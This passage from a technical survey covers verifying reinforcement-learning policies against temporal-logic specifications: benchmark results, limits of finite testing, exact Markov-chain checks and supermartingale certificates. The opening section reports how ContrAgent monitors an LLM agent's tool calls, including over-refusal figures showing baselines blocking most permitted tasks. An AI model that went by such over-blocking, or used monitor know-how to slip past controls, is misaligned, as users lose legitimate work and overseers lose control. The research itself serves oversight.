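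| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell to 45 per cent when the rules were only in the prompt, but stayed at 98 per cent with ContrAgent. Long procedures also had little effect on how well the automata worked. Agents with the rules in the prompt completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks with ten or more constraints, while those with ContrAgent completed at least 77 per cent.

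These results show that ContrAgent enforces safety rules, such as "no refund before approval". It never blocks a call because of a liveness rule, such as "a confirmation must eventually follow every refund", since an unfinished session can't have broken one. At the end of the session, it reminds the agent of any missing confirmation and records a failure if the agent still doesn't send one. Agent-C also checks for unmet obligations only when the session is about to end. If a rule requires a response to be the very next action, ContrAgent can force it by blocking every other call, but such a rule is a safety rule.

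Anand and colleagues' method can't easily fill this gap, because it needs a graph of everything that might happen, and nobody has one for conversations with customers. Many safety rules don't need such a graph. An agent can always obey "no refund before approval" by not issuing the refund. But it can't always obey a rule that requires a confirmation, because the model may never propose the necessary call.

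## Testing and proving a trained policy

A shield needs a graph of possible transitions, which designers often don't have. Without that graph, they have to find out whether the trained policy already meets its requirements. The easiest way is to run the policy and watch what it does.

### What neural agents achieve in tests

Most tests of neural agents on LTL tasks take place in simulated worlds, where the agent moves among coloured zones or lettered squares. Recent methods train one network for many formulas. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains its network on short random sequences of places to reach and avoid. When the agent receives an unfamiliar formula, the program builds the formula's automaton, lists the sequences that lead round an accepting cycle, and gives the network the one with the highest predicted value.

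On 16 complicated tasks that can be finished, DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100 per cent of episodes. Endless tasks have no such success rate, so Jackermeier and Abate counted completed cycles instead. On "blue infinitely often and green infinitely often", DeepLTL completed 4.2 cycles per episode on average, against 3.1 for an older method, GCRL-LTL. When the task also included yellow and forbade magenta, the figure for DeepLTL was 1.7. (Another older method, LTL2Action, doesn't support endless tasks at all, as *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) notes.)

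Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison in *SpecRLBench*, measuring how often agents broke a safety rule during endless tasks. Recurrence tasks require the agent to keep visiting several places, and persistence tasks require it to settle in one. Each figure is an average over five training runs, each tested 100 times.

| Environment and task | GCRL-LTL, runs with a violation | DeepLTL, runs with a violation | GenZ-LTL, runs with a violation | GenZ-LTL, accepting visits per safe run |
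|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters, recurrence | 56% | 37% | 3% | 49.5 |
| zones, recurrence | 46% | 34% | 4% | 54.9 |
| zones, persistence | 23% | 17% | 4% | 8,042 |
| robot arm, recurrence | 25% | 6% | 0% | 12.0 |
| robot arm, persistence | 18% | 3% | 0% | 1.0 |

The same group introduced GenZ-LTL in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025). It gives the network one target at a time and treats the places to avoid as a hard constraint. During training, a second function predicts the worst future violation from a state, and the policy may pursue reward only while that prediction stays at or below zero. DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL handle safety with thresholds that the designer has to set, and the right setting can differ between formulas. DeepLTL also trains with discounted reward, which carries the risks described earlier.

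In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) train a separate policy for each formula. Their method also predicts the lowest safety margin over the rest of the run and chooses only among actions for which that prediction is high enough. In one task, the robot must loop endlessly between two goals while avoiding a forbidden region. They counted a run as a success if the robot never entered the region and completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps. A simulated point robot succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs, a quadcopter in 82.5 per cent and a four-legged robot in 77.5 per cent. Two earlier methods never succeeded. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points for the point robot.

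In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Hau and Abate (2026) use an agent that keeps a probability distribution over possible models and plans with it. On a slippery 100-cell grid with two places to visit infinitely often, it completed an average of 4.5 cycles per test, compared with 3.9 for a method that learns no model. They also report 100 per cent satisfaction for a task that requires a cart to keep a pole upright, avoid a zone and visit a position infinitely often. No finite test can establish that the cart visits the position infinitely often, so the figure must measure something weaker than the formula.

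### What a finite run can show

A single fall into the pit during a test proves that the policy violates "never P", because anything that happens in finitely many steps has positive probability. A test without a fall gives only a statistical bound. Manganaris and colleagues report that a simulated robot arm completed a finite task safely in all 16 runs, so its failure rate is below about 17 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

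The bound also applies only to runs of the tested length. If the risk per step is constant, a policy that breaks a safety rule in 34 per cent of runs will break it in 98 per cent of runs ten times as long, and a rate of 4 per cent will rise to 34 per cent. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret without the length of the runs. *SpecRLBench* gives an episode limit of 1,000 steps for the zones, but the persistence runs in the table must have been longer, because they averaged 8,042 accepting visits.

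A finite test can neither prove nor refute that a policy will do something infinitely often. Suppose one robot completes fifty rounds quickly and then stops for good, while another takes ten times as long per round but never stops. A test that ends when the first robot finishes its fiftieth round will rank it far above the second, though only the second meets the requirement. A policy that can count its steps could even behave perfectly throughout the longest test anyone has run and start failing one step later.

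The reported measures are therefore proxies. The number of accepting visits measures how fast the agent makes progress, and the number of steps spent in a region measures how long it stays there. *SpecRLBench* counts accepting visits only in runs without a violation, so the columns for visits and violations have to be read together. GenZ-LTL's robot arm was safe in nearly every persistence run but averaged only one accepting visit, so it can hardly have settled in its region.

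Designers can learn more from tests if they know that the system is finite, can observe the policy's memory and know a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose $p_{\min}$ is 0.01 and a run has visited each state in a set of product states 690 times without leaving the set. If a given state had an exit, the run would have missed it with probability at most 0.001. The designer can then be fairly sure that the set is a bottom component and check whether it meets the Streett pairs. But another run of the same policy might end in a different set.

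### An exact check for finite models

If the designer has the whole transition table, no testing is necessary. The designer can inspect the bottom components of the policy's Markov chain in four steps:

1. Starting from the initial state, list every combination of place, automaton state and memory value that the policy can reach, with the transition probabilities between them.
2. Split this graph into strongly connected components and keep those that no transition leaves.
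3. For every pair $(L_i,U_i)$ and every bottom component, check that the component contains a state of $U_i$ if it contains one of $L_i$. A component that passes for all pairs is good.
4. If some reachable bottom component is bad, compute the probability of reaching a good one.

The first three steps determine whether the policy succeeds with probability one, and they take time roughly proportional to the size of the chain times the number of pairs. The fourth solves a system of linear equations for the success probabilities $x_s$, with $x_s=1$ in good bottom components, $x_s=0$ in bad ones, and $x_s=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{s'}$ elsewhere.

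The warehouse robot's one-bit policy alternates between dock and shelf by the long way. From the dock it can reach four combinations, which form a single bottom component: the dock, the junction on the way out, the shelf and the junction on the way back. This component contains neither P nor M, so the first and fourth pairs hold. It also contains both D and S, so the second and third hold. The policy therefore meets all four requirements with probability one.

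Now suppose a second policy treats the first trip as a self-test. If the long way fails three times in a row on that trip, the robot returns to the dock and waits there forever. Otherwise it follows the one-bit policy. The chain has a second bottom component, which consists only of the dock with the memory value "given up". The third pair fails there, because the dock belongs to $L_3$ and the component doesn't contain the shelf. Let $x_i$ be the probability of success from the junction after $i$ failures on the first trip. Then

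$$x_2=0.9,\qquad x_1=0.9+0.1\,x_2=0.99,\qquad x_0=0.9+0.1\,x_1=0.999 .$$

The second policy therefore satisfies a threshold of 0.99 but not the almost-sure specification.

If the robot applies the same rule on every trip, the round trip between dock and shelf has an exit, so it is no longer a bottom component. The only bottom component left is the dock with "given up", so the probability of success is zero. Yet this policy has about a 90 per cent chance of completing a test of 100 round trips without giving up, and it never breaks a safety rule.

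### Learning and checking in one tool

*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool of the same name that combines learning with this kind of check. Hahn, Perez and colleagues also used the tool to test their random sink. The user supplies a finite model and either an automaton or an LTL formula, which the tool translates into an automaton. A learner such as Q-learning then interacts with the model step by step, without access to the table, and receives rewards from one of several built-in constructions. When training ends, Mungojerrie builds the Markov chain of the learned policy and passes it to a probabilistic model checker. The checker can also compute the best probability any policy could achieve, which shows how far the learned policy falls short.

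In one example, a gambler starts with 5 units and bets on fair coin tosses. The aim is to reach 7 units without falling to exactly one unit more than once. Mungojerrie learned a policy that succeeds with probability 5/7 and never leaves the gambler with exactly one unit. Betting two units when holding 5, three when holding 3 and one when holding 6 achieves the same result.

Another experiment shows a failure that the model checker can detect. Hahn and colleagues gave the learner two automata for the objective "eventually always $x$, or infinitely often $y$". Both express the objective exactly, but one requires the agent to commit irreversibly to the first alternative at some point. The model has 108 decision nodes in two long chains, and the agent enters one chain at random. One chain shows $x$ for a long time and then only $y$, and the other does the reverse. After 2,000 training episodes,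 the automaton without the commitment reliably led to a policy that succeeds with probability 1. With the other automaton, most learned policies committed too soon and succeeded with probability 0.5.

The tool accepts parity conditions and single Streett or Rabin pairs, but not multiple pairs. Users would first have to combine the warehouse robot's four pairs into one condition, for instance with the four-state Büchi automaton used earlier for its rewards. They would also need to check the priority convention, since the parity automaton in the paper accepts when the largest recurring priority is odd.

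The model checker needs the full table even though the learner doesn't. This isn't a problem for a simulator with a modest number of discrete states, but the zones and the robot arm have continuous positions and speeds, so nobody can list their states.

### Supermartingale certificates

The gambler's 5/7 can be explained without listing any states. The bets are fair, so the expected wealth is always 5. Reaching 7 with probability above 5/7 would raise it above 5, so no policy can do better. This kind of proof uses a supermartingale, a function of the state whose expected value can't rise, and it also works when there are infinitely many states.

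Suppose a fixed policy moves the system at random from state $x$ to state $x'$. To prove that it reaches a target set $T$, one looks for a function $V\ge 0$ and a number $\varepsilon>0$ with

$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]\le V(x)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every } x\notin T .$$

$V$ starts at $V(x_0)$, falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average and can't become negative. Therefore the expected time to reach $T$ is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, so the policy reaches $T$ with probability one.

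In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) extend the idea to Streett pairs. For a pair $(L,U)$, the certificate is a function $V\ge 0$ with constants $\varepsilon>0$ and $M\ge 0$ such that

$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]\le V(x)-\varepsilon\,\mathbf 1_L(x)+M\,\mathbf 1_U(x),$$

where $\mathbf 1_L(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $L$ and 0 otherwise. Every visit to $L$ uses up some of $V$, and only visits to $U$ can replenish it.

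Abate, Giacobbe and Roy use a convergence theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, but a short calculation also proves the claim. Consider the part of a run before its $(k+1)$-th visit to $U$. During this part, visits to $U$ add at most $kM$ to the expected value of $V$. Since $V$ can't become negative, the expected number of visits to $L$ is at most

$$\frac{V(x_0)+kM}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is finite, so with probability one the run visits $L$ only finitely often in that part. If the run visits $U$ at most $k$ times in total, that part is the whole run. This holds for every $k$, so with probability one a run that visits $U$ only finitely often also visits $L$ only finitely often, as the pair requires.

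For the warehouse robot's third pair, which requires visits to the shelf, $V$ can be the expected number of steps to the shelf under the one-bit policy:

| State | $V$ | Expected $V$ after one step |
|---|---|---|
| junction, on the way back | 3.11 | 2.11 |
| dock | 2.11 | 1.11 |
| junction, on the way out | 1.11 | 0.11 |
| shelf | 0 | 3.11 |

The function falls by 1 in every state except the shelf, so the condition holds with $\varepsilon=1$ and $M=3.11$. Each pair needs its own function, but all the functions must use the same policy. The inequality only has to hold on a set of states that contains the starting point and the system never leaves. If this set excludes the pit, the proof also establishes "never P".

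With continuous states, suppose a robot's distance $x$ from the dock along a rail changes by $x'=0.9x+w$, where $w$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01. Take $V(x)=x^2$. Then

$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid x]=0.81x^2+0.01=V(x)-(0.19x^2-0.01).$$

When $|x|$ is above 0.32, the expected fall is at least 0.009. With $U=\{|x|\le 0.32\}$, $L$ the whole rail, $\varepsilon=0.009$ and $M=0.019$, the condition holds everywhere. The robot therefore comes within 0.32 of the dock infinitely often with probability one. The proof gives little information about speed. From $x=10$, it bounds the expected time to the first visit by about 11,000 steps, whereas without noise the robot would cover the distance in about 33.

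Abate, Giacobbe and Roy also search for certificates automatically. The designer chooses a form for $V$ and the policy, for example polynomials of a certain degree with unknown coefficients, and a solver looks for coefficients that satisfy the inequality everywhere. The method needs the system's equations in a form that lets the solver compute the expected value of $V$ after a step. Given such equations, it finds a certificate whenever one of the chosen form exists. Their examples are small, and the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables and the degree.

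If the probability of success is below one, a second function can bound the probability of failure. Suppose $W\ge 0$ is at least 1 in every bad state and its expected value never rises. Then the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most $W(x_0)$. For the robot with the self-test, let $W$ be 1 once it has given up. On the first trip, let $W$ be 0.001 at the dock, and let it be 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 at the junction after zero, one and two failures. Let it be 0 everywhere else. This proves that the robot gives up with probability at most 0.001. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik, Sadeghi and Žikelić, 2025) develops certificates that give such bounds for all objectives an automaton can express.

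### Networks that propose certificates

A polynomial may be too simple to serve as $V$ for a neural policy, but a second network can be used instead. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2022) uses this method to prove that a system almost surely settles in a given region. A learner trains the network to satisfy the inequality at sample points. A verifier then checks the inequality over the whole region and returns any points where it fails, which the learner includes when it trains again. The proof relies only on the verifier's result, so errors in training can't make it wrong.

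The verifier can't check infinitely many states one by one, so it checks a grid. Suppose every state is within $\tau$ of a grid point. Let $L_V$ limit how fast $V$ changes with the state, and let $L_F$ limit how fast the next state changes with the current one when the noise is the same. If a grid point $\tilde x$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E[V(x')\mid\tilde x]\le V(\tilde x)-\varepsilon-\tau L_V(1+L_F),$$

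then every state within $\tau$ of it satisfies the original inequality, because moving from $\tilde x$ to such a state raises the left side by at most $\tau L_VL_F$ and lowers $V$ by at most $\tau L_V$. The same check works for a Streett pair if the grid respects the borders of $L$ and $U$.

The grid limits this method to systems with few variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points and one with eight needs $10^{16}$. Lechner and colleagues' experiments used systems with two variables, including an inverted pendulum. Refining the grid only where the inequality is nearly violated saves many points, but the number needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The method also needs the equations of motion and the distribution of the noise. If the search fails, the policy may still be correct, since training may have failed to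 find a certificate.

### Replacing the system with a finite one

The alternative is to replace the continuous system with a finite model and run the exact check on that. If the equations are known, the designer can divide the space into cells and compute, for each pair of cells, the lowest and highest probability of moving from a point in one to the other. These limits define a robust MDP, in which an opponent picks the probabilities within them. If the policy succeeds whatever the opponent picks, it succeeds in the real system too, provided that each cell lies entirely inside or outside every labelled region. When a lower limit is zero, the proof can't rely on that transition. Smaller cells may raise the limit, but the number of cells grows as fast as the number of grid points.

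In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) train a network to compress each state into a short string of bits, instead of using a grid. Together with the network, they train a finite model of how the strings change and a simpler policy that works on them. Fourteen bits give 16,384 abstract states, few enough for a model checker to handle. The method needs only sampled runs, not the equations, and they tested it on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft.

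The guarantee concerns discounted values, for example the probability of reaching a target with each step of delay discounted by $\gamma$. Let $\ell$ be the average total variation distance between the abstract model's prediction of the next string and the true distribution, with states weighted by how often the policy visits them. Let $e$ be the average difference between the true value and the abstract one. The error in a state is at most $\gamma$ times the expected error one step later plus the error of the prediction. Averaging over the visited states gives $e\le\gamma(e+\ell)$, hence

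$$e\le\frac{\gamma\,\ell}{1-\gamma}.$$

The designer can estimate $\ell$ from samples, with a known margin of error. But the bound grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and it allows large errors in rarely visited states.

Such a bound isn't enough for requirements that must hold forever. The earlier robot, which gives up after three failures in a row on any trip, is an example. If each training episode restarts when the robot gives up, an abstraction that ignores giving up is wrong about once in a thousand trips of about four steps each, so $\ell$ is about 0.00024. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted values differ by at most 0.024 on average. But the probability of visiting the shelf infinitely often is one for the abstract robot and zero for the real one.
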